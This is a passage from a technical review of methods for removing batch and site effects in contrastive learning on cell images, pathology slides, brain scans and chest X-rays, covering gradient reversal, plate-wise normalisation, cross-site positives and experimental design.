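| Masked autoencoder, different wells | 34.8 | 44.3 | 13.5 | 30.9 |
| Masked autoencoder, one well | 33.8 | 40.8 | 13.7 | 30.3 |
| CellCLIP | 35.4 | 41.6 | 14.5 | 30.7 |
| OpenPhenom | 30.0 | 35.2 | 15.8 | 28.1 |
| Network trained on photographs | 34.2 | 42.0 | 14.4 | 30.5 |
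| CellProfiler | 36.1 | 44.4 | 16.0 | 33.0 |

When both views came from the same well, the method did worse than a network that had never been trained on cells. Taking the views from different wells raised the method's score on every database, by 2.8 to 11.7 points. The same change helped the masked autoencoder much less, as expected from the shortcut argument for a model trained by reconstruction.

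Some of the gain may be unrelated to batch effects. Two wells contain different cells, so the encoder also learns to ignore ordinary variation between cell populations. The program may even pick both wells from the same plate, so the pair still shares that plate's stain and lighting. Huang and colleagues did not measure how much batch information remained.

CellCLIP is a contrastive method that matches images to written descriptions of the treatment. CWA-MSN scored higher than CellCLIP on all four databases with a network about 1/67 the size. It also beat OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder, on three databases and tied with it on Reactome, after training on less than a tenth as many images. But CellProfiler's hand-designed measurements scored about the same as CWA-MSN on three of the databases, and in a separate test of linking compounds to their target genes, OpenPhenom did slightly better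 than CWA-MSN at the highest dose.

### ScanGen's attraction and repulsion

Matched acquisitions provide cleaner pairs than treatment labels, because both images show the same tissue. ScanGen, the method in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, uses them to train a small network on top of a frozen encoder. For slide *m* on scanners 1 and 2 and a different slide *n* on scanner 1, the loss is

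$$(1-\alpha)\,d(m_1, m_2)^2 + \alpha\,\max\bigl(0,\; r - d(m_1, n_1)\bigr)^2$$

where *d* is one minus the cosine similarity of the small network's outputs. The first term pulls two scans of one slide together. By itself it would be satisfied if every slide had the same output, so the second term pushes different slides apart until their distance reaches *r*. Both slides in the second term come from the same scanner, so encoding the scanner cannot separate them. The developers set *r* close to 1, which stops the repulsion once two slides are roughly at right angles, and α between 0.12 and 0.21, which gives most of the weight to attraction.

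The small network learned from this loss and from a second task, predicting a mutation in the EGFR gene using 1,144 labelled lung-cancer slides. The matched data came from 323 other specimens, each scanned on six scanners. ScanGen used 54 of these specimens for training and 224 for testing.

They measured disagreement between scanners as the standard deviation of a slide's prediction scores divided by the absolute value of their mean. Disagreement fell for all five encoders, from 0.389 to 0.121 for Phikon but only from 0.450 to 0.414 for Prov-GigaPath. Accuracy also improved, with the AUC for predicting the mutation rising by between 0.011 and 0.034.

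The measure of disagreement has a weakness because it depends on the mean score, which can be close to zero when scores can be positive or negative. For example, scores of 0.5 and 1.5 give a value of 0.5, but adding 1 to both halves the value to 0.25 even though they are still just as far apart. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a shift in the mean score rather than better agreement.

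Training with more kinds of scanner helped, up to about five. Training with three improved agreement across all six scanners by 27%. Combinations that included two models from the same manufacturer were most often among the worst, presumably because the network learns from them to ignore only small differences.

### Patients with the same diagnosis at different sites

*M2LG-DG* (Hasan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pairs different people who have the same diagnosis, because it is harder to send a patient to six brain scanners than to scan a slide six times. Its network distinguishes people with major depression from healthy volunteers using each person's age, sex, years of education and functional MRI, which records brain activity over time.

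In ordinary supervised contrastive learning, everyone with the anchor's diagnosis is a positive. Hasan and colleagues accept only those scanned at another site. For person *i*, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(z_i^\top z_k/\tau)}$$

where *P*(*i*) contains the people in the mini-batch with the same diagnosis from other sites. The denominator includes everyone else in the mini-batch. People with the same diagnosis from the same site therefore act as negatives, so the loss pushes apart some people who have the same illness.

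Hasan and colleagues used data from 1,212 patients and 1,057 healthy volunteers at 22 Chinese sites. They held out four sites, one at a time, and trained on the other 21. The average AUC was 0.695 with the contrastive term and 0.678 without it. The best of 13 competing methods reached 0.673.

The experiment does not test whether requiring pairs to come from different sites matters, because it does not include ordinary supervised contrastive learning for comparison. The requirement may have changed little. Each mini-batch held 32 people drawn at random from 21 sites, so most pairs of people with the same diagnosis would have come from different sites anyway.

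### Gradient reversal

Adversarial training requires knowing only which batch each sample came from, whereas changing the positives requires knowledge of the content. The usual technique is gradient reversal, which several of the earlier experiments used. One training step goes as follows.

1. The encoder computes its embeddings, and a small classifier predicts each sample's batch from them.
2. The program calculates the classifier's error and changes the classifier's weights to reduce it.
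3. As the gradient passes from the classifier back to the encoder, the program reverses its sign and multiplies it by a weight *w*. The encoder's weights therefore change so as to increase the classifier's error.
4. The encoder also receives the usual gradient from the contrastive loss.

The classifier tries to minimise its own loss, *L*(batch), while the encoder tries to minimise

$$L_{\text{contrastive}} - w\,L_{\text{batch}}$$

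With *B* equally common batches, encoding the batch can lower the contrastive loss by ln *B*. It also lets a perfect classifier reduce its loss from ln *B* to zero, which adds *w* ln *B* to the encoder's loss, where *w* is the weight on the classifier term. If *w* is below 1, the encoder can still lower its total loss by encoding the batch. Encoding the batch lowers the contrastive loss by less when other features already identify the positive, so a lower weight may sometimes be enough. If the weight is high, the encoder may discard any content that helps to predict the batch.

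### A site adversary for chest X-rays

In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) tested whether removing site information improves transfer. They trained a SimCLR-type encoder on unlabelled X-rays from the NIH and from Stanford's CheXpert collection, with half of each mini-batch from each source. A second version added gradient reversal to *h*, the embedding that later classifiers use. They then froze each encoder, trained a linear classifier to detect pneumonia in NIH images, and tested it on images from a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) competition.

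Ordinary contrastive training raised the AUC on the RSNA images to 0.780, from 0.674 for a network trained on photographs. But a linear classifier using the embedding still identified whether an image came from NIH or CheXpert with 98.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the adversary lowered that accuracy to 85.0%, but it also lowered the AUC to 0.724.

The fall in AUC is uncertain. The AUC's standard deviation over three training runs rose from 0.020 to 0.096 with the adversary, so those runs differed from one another by more than the average fall. The pneumonia classifier was also trained on only 240 positive examples. On CheXpert's validation images the adversary seemed to help, raising the AUC from 0.731 to 0.800, but that set had only eight cases of pneumonia.

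Bouaziz and Chebouba chose *w* = 0.2 after a small search with one training run. By the calculation above, encoding the site could lower the contrastive loss by up to ln 2 = 0.69, while the adversarial term would add at most 0.14 to the encoder's loss. This may be why so much site information remained. Filling each mini-batch from one site would remove the reduction in contrastive loss instead of offsetting it with a penalty, but they did not try this.

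The study treats the RSNA images as coming from a held-out hospital, but the competition's organisers took the X-rays from the NIH collection and had radiologists relabel them, so this is a weak test of transfer to a new hospital. Even so, the results don't support the idea that less site information means better transfer, because the site was easier to predict from the encoder that did best on the RSNA images.

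Gradient reversal has had mixed results on cell images. In *Closing the Domain Gap in Biomedical Imaging by In-Context Control Samples*, Sanchez-Fernandez, Pinetz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on JUMP images to recognise eight drug mechanisms, using labels and no contrastive loss. An ordinary network was right 93.9% of the time on familiar runs and 86.2% on new ones. Gradient reversal raised accuracy on new runs to 91.1%, whereas it had lowered accuracy on new runs of RxRx1.

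In transfer between two laboratories, gradient reversal lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 63.9% in one direction and from 49.8% to 32.4% in the other. The first drop is well within the variation between training runs, but the second is not. As on RxRx1, the adversary did not train the encoder to ignore differences absent from the training batches.

### Normalising each batch separately

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, named after the machine-learning kind of batch. For each channel, such a layer computes

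$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the mini-batch, and γ and β are learned. In ordinary training, a mini-batch contains images from many plates. After training, the layers use stored averages from the training data.

*Incorporating knowledge of plates in batch normalization improves generalization of deep learning for microscopy images* (Lin and Lu, 2022) introduces batch effects normalization, which fills each mini-batch with images from a single experimental batch. The batch normalization layers then compute the mean and standard deviation from that experimental batch alone, and so remove any shift or scaling its images share. For a new experimental batch, the layers recompute both from its images, without labels.

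For example, suppose untreated cells have a brightness of 10 on plate A and treated cells 12. Plate B has a lamp half as bright, so its values are 5 and 6. With equal numbers of all four groups, a mixed mini-batch gives these results:

| Cells | Brightness | Normalised, mixed plates | Normalised, each plate separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate A, untreated | 10 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Plate A, treated | 12 | 1.3 | 1 |
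| Plate B, untreated | 5 | −1.1 | −1 |
| Plate B, treated | 6 | −0.8 | 1 |

After mixed normalisation, the treated cells on plate A are closer to the untreated cells on plate A than to the treated cells on plate B. Normalising each plate separately makes the treated cells match exactly. The network repeats this normalisation at many layers, so it can remove shifts in more complex features as well as in brightness, but it cannot restore fine detail lost through poor focus.

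Tong and colleagues tested this approach on new runs of RxRx1, where it raised a treatment classifier's accuracy from 70.3% to 86.0%, a gain similar to the one Sypetkowski and colleagues found with AdaBN. On RxRx1-WILDS, a harder version with three colour channels instead of six, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 40.4%.

Tong and colleagues' method, ABRA, instead prepares the network for batch effects not present in its training data. During training, it shifts and stretches the channels to make classification as hard as possible. Without using averages from the new runs, it reached 74.6% on RxRx1. Combining it with plate-wise averages gave 87.0%, one point more than those averages alone, but on RxRx1-WILDS the combination did slightly worse.

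In Sanchez-Fernandez and colleagues' results on JUMP, most of the benefit came from adapting to the new run at test time rather than from changing the training. Recomputing the averages only for the new runs gave 92.8% accuracy, and also using single-batch averages in training gave 93.5%. Both are close to the 93.9% on familiar runs, and the difference between them is within the variation between test splits. Between laboratories, the full version did much better than gradient reversal, raising accuracy from 67.0% to 87.4% in one direction and from 49.8% to 79.5% in the other.

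### When a new batch has a different mix of treatments

Plate-wise normalisation relies on different batches having similar content. If plate B held only treated cells, their average would include the effect of the treatment, and the layer would subtract that effect too. Sanchez-Fernandez and colleagues tested this by making the mix of mechanisms in the new runs increasingly uneven. Accuracy with recomputed averages fell from 85.1% under a mild imbalance to 22.9% under a severe one, while the unadapted network stayed at 86.2%. Guessing would give 12.5%.

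Their remedy is to include untreated control wells in the averages. If a mini-batch has *L* treated and *C* control images, and the treated images differ from the controls by δ on average, the estimated batch mean is wrong by

$$\frac{L}{L + C}\,\delta$$

Training on equal numbers of treated and control images halves the error. With control wells included, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 89.4% as the imbalance grew.

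Using the controls alone would remove this error but would leave fewer images to average. In tests between laboratories, switching to control-only averages after ordinary training reduced accuracy to chance. Networks that also used control-only averages in training reached 54% to 66%. The layers therefore need averages from the same kind of images in training and in use.

### One sampler, two changes

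Lin and Lu report large gains for both supervised and unsupervised learning. In the unsupervised case, filling the mini-batch from one plate also changes the negatives. Their code, Microsoft's *Batch Effects Normalization (BEN)*, turns ordinary SimCLR into the new version by switching one setting from random sampling to plate sampling. All of an anchor's negatives then come from its own plate, so the change removes the reward for encoding the plate while the normalization layers subtract the plate's average.

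A treatment classifier has no negatives, so the supervised results show that normalisation alone can help a great deal. They do not show how much same-plate negatives add in SimCLR. Any test of same-batch negatives on a network with batch normalisation has the same problem separating the two effects.

Two experiments could separate the effect of the negatives from the effect of normalisation. The first would use plate mini-batches with a network that normalises each image separately, as most transformers do, so that only the negatives change. The second would use mixed mini-batches but compute the normalisation averages separately for each plate, so that only the normalisation changes. The second would also allow cross-batch positives, which are impossible when every image in a mini-batch comes from one plate.

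| Method | What it needs to know | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-batch consistency learning | Treatment and batch of each image | Technical traces that follow a treatment between batches, such as a fixed well position |
| CWA-MSN | Treatment of each well | Plate effects when both wells are on one plate, and fixed well positions |
| ScanGen | Which scans show the same slide, and the scanner used for each | The frozen encoder, and differences in staining |
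| Cross-site positives for brain scans | Diagnosis and site of each person | Anything else that patients at different sites share, such as medication |
| Gradient reversal | Batch of each sample | The contrastive reward for encoding the batch, and differences absent from the training batches |
| Batch effects normalization | Batch of each sample, with enough varied samples from every new batch | Differences within a batch, and those that are not a shift or stretch of the network's channels |

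## When does removing the batch remove real signal?

Methods that remove batch effects rely on recorded batch labels, so they can also remove real differences that correlate with those labels. How much real signal they remove depends on how treatments, diagnoses or cell types vary within and between batches.

### Eight treatments and four plate layouts

Suppose a screen tests eight equally common treatments. Identifying the treatment of a random image takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The encoder trains with same-plate negatives, so all 256 candidates come from the anchor's plate.

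If every plate holds all eight treatments, an encoder that captures the treatment narrows the candidates to 32, and the loss falls by 2.08 (3 bits), from 5.55 to ln 32 = 3.47. If each plate holds only two treatments, half of the candidates share the anchor's treatment, and capturing it lowers the loss by 0.69 (1 bit). With one treatment per plate, all the candidates share it, and capturing it does not lower the loss.

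| Treatments on each plate | Candidates left | Loss | Bits to learn within a plate | Bits fixed by the plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 3.47 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 64 | 4.16 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 128 | 4.85 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 256 | 5.55 | 0 | 3 |

For any treatment *T* and batch *Z*, the information splits in the same way:

$$H(T) = H(T \mid Z) + I(T; Z)$$

Same-batch negatives reward the encoder only for the first term, the differences between treatments within a batch, and not for the second, which the batch already determines. In RxRx1, for example, identifying one of the 1,108 treatments takes 10.1 bits. The treatments came in four fixed groups of 277, so same-plate negatives could reward at most 8.1 of those bits. The other two identify the treatment's group. InfoCORE keeps some reward for this part because it only reduces the weight of negatives from other batches.

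The single bit in the third row is per comparison, so the embedding may hold more than one bit in total. If treatments A and B always share a plate, the encoder never has to distinguish either of them from C. But if each of the 28 possible pairs shares a plate somewhere, an encoder that treats all plates alike has to distinguish all eight treatments. An encoder that recognises the plate could instead use a separate two-way code for each plate.

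### When batch and content coincide

With one treatment per plate, the problem is no longer specific to contrastive learning. Suppose that untreated cells on plate A have a brightness of 10 and treated cells on plate B have a brightness of 12. The drug may have added 2. It may also have done nothing while plate B had a brighter lamp, or added 5 while a weaker lamp took away 3. If *t* is the effect of the treatment and *b* that of the plate, then

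$$t + b = (t + c) + (b - c)$$

for any number *c*, so all these explanations fit the data equally well. More cells from the same two plates would not help, and neither would a better encoder. Separating the two effects requires an outside assumption, for instance that the lamp did not change.

*Risk-conscious correction of batch effects*, a paper on gene-expression data, describes this layout as extreme but not uncommon. It adds that batches typically differ more than treatments do, so the genes that appear to respond most strongly may be false positives.

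Repeating the experiment helps even if each plate holds only one treatment. If treatment A fills ten plates and treatment B another ten, the plate effects vary while the treatment effects recur, so averaging over plates can separate them. This assumes that plate effects are not correlated with treatment, as they would be if one technician had handled all the A plates. Drawing negatives from the same plate still does not reward the model for encoding the treatment, but drawing positives from different plates with the same treatment does.

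When batch and treatment partly overlap, analysts often subtract the estimated batch effect while preserving known differences between groups. *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* warns that this can produce exaggerated confidence in later analyses. All samples in a batch share the error in its estimated effect, and an analysis that treats the corrected samples as independent ignores this shared error.

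### Site and diagnosis in TCGA

TCGA comes close to one treatment per plate because each of its source codes belongs to one institution and one cancer type. *Biased data, biased AI* (Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of code 02, which stands for glioblastoma, a brain tumour, from MD Anderson. The laboratory batches follow the same pattern. In the list published by the GDC, which distributes the data, batches 1 to 8 contain only glioblastoma and batch 9 contains only ovarian cancer.

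Negatives with the anchor's source code would therefore all have the anchor's cancer type, so the loss would not train the encoder to tell cancers apart. Drawing negatives from the same institution would be less restrictive, because many institutions have several codes. *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports 395 codes but only 147 named source sites in its development data. Even so, Dehkharghanian and colleagues found that 57 of 141 institutions had supplied a single cancer type, though inconsistent names may have inflated that number slightly. Researchers can also select a subset in which institution and cancer type overlap less, as de Jong and colleagues did with five centres and five cancers.

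Dehkharghanian and colleagues tested whether training a network to recognize cancer types also teaches it to recognize the institution a slide came from. They compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other, KimiaNet, trained to classify TCGA slides by cancer type. A small classifier identified which of the 24 largest contributing institutions a slide came from with 70% accuracy using the first network's embeddings and 86% using KimiaNet's. Within single cancer types, accuracy was also higher with KimiaNet, by 14 percentage points on average, so cancer type alone does not explain its advantage. But training on tissue may have made KimiaNet better at representing tissue images in general, including their technical traces.

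### Keeping sites apart in cross-validation

*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) measured how much such site signatures inflate published accuracy. The study covered more than 3,000 TCGA patients with six types of cancer. Networks trained to recognise the site reached an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given only clinical facts, such as age and tumour stage, averaged 0.623, which suggests most of the signature is not due to differences between patients. Normalising the stain left the AUC above 0.85 for every cancer.

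They then trained networks to predict 58 clinical and genetic features, using two forms of three-fold cross-validation. Both forms split the patients into three parts and use a network trained on two parts to predict the third, repeating this for each part. The standard form spreads each site's patients across all three parts, while preserved-site cross-validation keeps them together in one. For the preserved-site form, an optimisation program groups the sites so that the feature being predicted is about equally common in each part.

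Keeping sites apart lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. The networks could no longer predict 20 of the 56 features that they could predict under the standard procedure. The table lists some of the larger drops.

| Feature | Cancer | AUC, sites mixed | AUC, sites apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
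| Survival for three years without progression | Lung, squamous cell | 0.589 | 0.485 |

Part of the fall could come from unfamiliar stains rather than a shortcut. However, predictions of tumour grade and other features that pathologists can see under the microscope hardly got worse, although the stains were just as unfamiliar. The errors on ancestry also point to a shortcut. The University of Chicago was the only site where most of the breast-cancer patients had African ancestry, and networks trained on its slides more often misclassified its patients of European ancestry as having African ancestry. Only three of the 20 patients in that test had European ancestry, so this is an illustration rather than a reliable measurement.

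Preserved-site cross-validation gives a more realistic estimate of accuracy, but it does not change what a network learns. It can also hide real biology because, as Howard and colleagues note, a network cannot learn a true association that occurs at only one site if it has never trained on that site.

In a study of gene activity, the overlap between site and cancer type mattered most for rectal and colon tumours. Chowdhury and Kamal (2026), in *Ensemble Classification and Cancer-Specific Gene Signatures from Quality-Aware Hybrid Gene Selection*, trained classifiers to distinguish 33 cancer types in TCGA. Each of the 672 source codes in their development data contained only one cancer type. When they kept training and test samples from sharing a source code, accuracy averaged over the types fell only from 94.7% to 92.0%. Nearly all of the fall came from rectal tumours, where the share correctly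 recognised dropped from 68% to 33%, and colon tumours, where it dropped from 85% to 58%.

Earlier work had found colon and rectal tumours almost indistinguishable at the molecular level, so the source was probably one of the few cues for telling them apart. Most other cancers have a strong signal of their own that recurs at many sites, like a treatment repeated on many plates. Part of the rectal drop may be due to lost training data, because one code supplied 44% of the rectal tumours and holding it out removed them from training. The leukaemia samples all came from one site, so Chowdhury and Kamal could not test that cancer.

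Comparing patients only within a source code removes real signal along with the site signature. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (2026) made this comparison for tumour mutation burden, the number of mutations in a tumour's DNA, using five large encoders. The AUC fell from 0.84–0.88 to 0.60–0.69. Cancer types differ in mutation burden, and comparing within codes discards that difference too. SPECTRA's lower scores on TCGA cancer types are hard to interpret for the same reason.

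### Choosing what counts as the batch

Analysts of single-cell data have to decide which variable to treat as the batch, and Li, Lücken and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward informed batch correction for single-cell transcriptome integration* that the right choice depends on the research question. Removing differences between donors helps an analyst find cell types that everyone shares, but it would remove the signal in a study of how people vary.

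The most common choice is the sample number. If each sample comes from one donor, same-sample negatives have the same drawback as same-person negatives in EEG diagnosis. They could still reward the encoder for separating cell types, but not for capturing the disease.

Correction can also merge cell types. Li, Lücken and colleagues report that integrating the 14 datasets in the Human Lung Cell Atlas made megakaryocytes (the cells that produce platelets) and regulatory T cells indistinguishable from other cells, although the original studies had identified both. As Islander showed, a high overall score does not rule out such losses.

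### SCIL and the strength of the correction

Makino, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Contrastive Block Disentanglement*, introduced a method that lets the researcher set how strongly to remove the batch. They first called it SCBD and later SCIL. It requires both a content label and a batch label for every image, and trains two encoders. The content encoder places images with the same content label close together, whatever their batch. The batch encoder does the same for images from the same batch. A further term, the invariance loss, penalises the content encoder if an image matches others from its own batch more or less readily than those from elsewhere. The total is

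$$L_{\text{content}} + L_{\text{batch}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{invariance}}$$

and a larger α pushes more batch information out of the content embedding.

Makino and colleagues tested SCIL on tumour detection, using a version of Camelyon with lymph-node patches from five hospitals. Raising α lowered accuracy at the familiar hospitals but raised it on the held-out test data, from 61.9% at α = 0 to 72.7% at α = 192. They chose 192 after seeing the test results, so the reported gain is somewhat inflated. Choosing α is also hard in practice, because tuning for accuracy at the familiar hospitals would lead to a low value, and a new hospital may have no labelled images to tune on.

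A simple calculation shows why removing the batch completely can be costly. Suppose that two hospitals supply equal numbers of patches, 80% of them tumour at one hospital and 20% at the other. If the embeddings have the same distribution at both, any classifier that uses them must label the same share *q* as tumour at both. Its average error is then at least

$$\frac{|0.8 - q| + |q - 0.2|}{2} \ge 0.3$$

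so its accuracy cannot exceed 70%, however easy the tumours are to see. An embedding that captured tumours perfectly would allow 100%, but it would also identify the hospital 80% of the time. The limit applies equally to gradient reversal and to any other method that makes the embedding independent of the batch. With equal tumour rates, the limit disappears.

SCIL's second test came closer to this favourable case. In an optical pooled screen, cells with different genetic changes grow together in the same wells. The data contained 26 million cells with 5,050 genetic perturbations in 34 wells, an average of about 150 cells per perturbation per well. With each well treated as a batch, SCIL preserved more biological signal than CellProfiler and other methods while retaining less information about the well. The test included no new wells, so it does not show how the encoder would perform on one.

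Makino and colleagues expect SCIL to help only where features that raise accuracy on familiar data lower it on new data. They cite a study of 172 datasets in which accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data usually rose together. SCIL brought no gain on PACS or VLCS, two standard collections for testing image classifiers on new sources.

### Unrecorded steps and well positions

Batch numbers seldom record everything that happened to a sample. *Randomization in Laboratory Procedure Is Key to Obtaining Reproducible Microarray Results* describes an experiment in which four laboratories processed the same RNA samples five times in total on chips that measure gene activity. In two runs, staff washed the samples from males and females separately. In two others, they grouped the samples by strain at a different step. Each time, the list of genes that seemed to differ by sex or strain was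 substantially longer than in the runs without that grouping. Since the RNA was the same, the processing probably accounts for most of the extra genes.

Public archives rarely record such details. Drawing negatives from the same laboratory would not have helped here, because the washing groups were within one laboratory. An encoder could still have used the traces of washing to separate males from females.

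Well position causes the same problem inside a plate. If the eight treatments in the earlier example always occupy the same eight wells, an encoder can get all 3 bits by encoding position alone. Same-plate negatives leave this shortcut open because the candidates differ in position. Cross-batch positives also leave it open, as explained above. Only negatives from the same position would remove the reward for encoding position, but they would also remove the reward for encoding the treatment.

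### What experimental design can do

Random assignment breaks the link between treatment and technique before any training starts. *RIPOSTE*, a framework for planning laboratory studies, recommends randomising within each batch, with balanced numbers of samples from every treatment group. Randomisation also protects against unanticipated confounders, such as washing order, provided the samples are still in random order at that step.

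In a small study, a single random draw can still leave treatment correlated with batch. If a laboratory randomly divides four treated and four untreated samples between two batches of four, the chance of an even split is only 51%. In 46% of cases one batch gets three treated samples and the other gets one, and in 3% treatment and batch coincide completely. Balancing the groups within each batch, known as blocking, avoids this. According to *Omixer*, the risk grows with many small batches and several biological variables. That paper and *Covariate balanced allocation of samples to batches* both offer ways to plan the layout. The plan should include positions as well as batches. *Stratified randomization controls better for batch effects in 450K methylation analysis* treats both the chip and the row on the chip as sources of variation.

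When treatments cannot appear on every plate, putting the same controls on each plate provides a reference. In the brightness example, suppose that plate B also has untreated wells, with a brightness of 11.5. The plate then accounts for 1.5 of the difference and the drug for 0.5. This assumes that the plate affects treated and untreated cells equally, which may not be true if the drug changes how much stain the cells absorb.

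Replicates are most useful when they are on separate plates. Sixteen wells on one plate share that plate's effect, so averaging them does not reduce it. Spreading them over four plates cuts the variance due to plate effects to a quarter, if those effects are independent. Moving the treatment to a different position on each plate reduces position effects in the same way.

Matched acquisitions can help even when site and diagnosis coincide. If one hospital supplies only healthy tissue and another only tumours, researchers can measure the scanner's effect by scanning some slides from each hospital on both scanners. They can't measure the effects of fixation and staining this way, because those steps happen before scanning. They also can't randomly assign patients to hospitals or diseases. Howard and colleagues suggest having a single centre stain and scan all the tissue, which would remove two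 sources of the site signature but leave fixation and the differences between patients.
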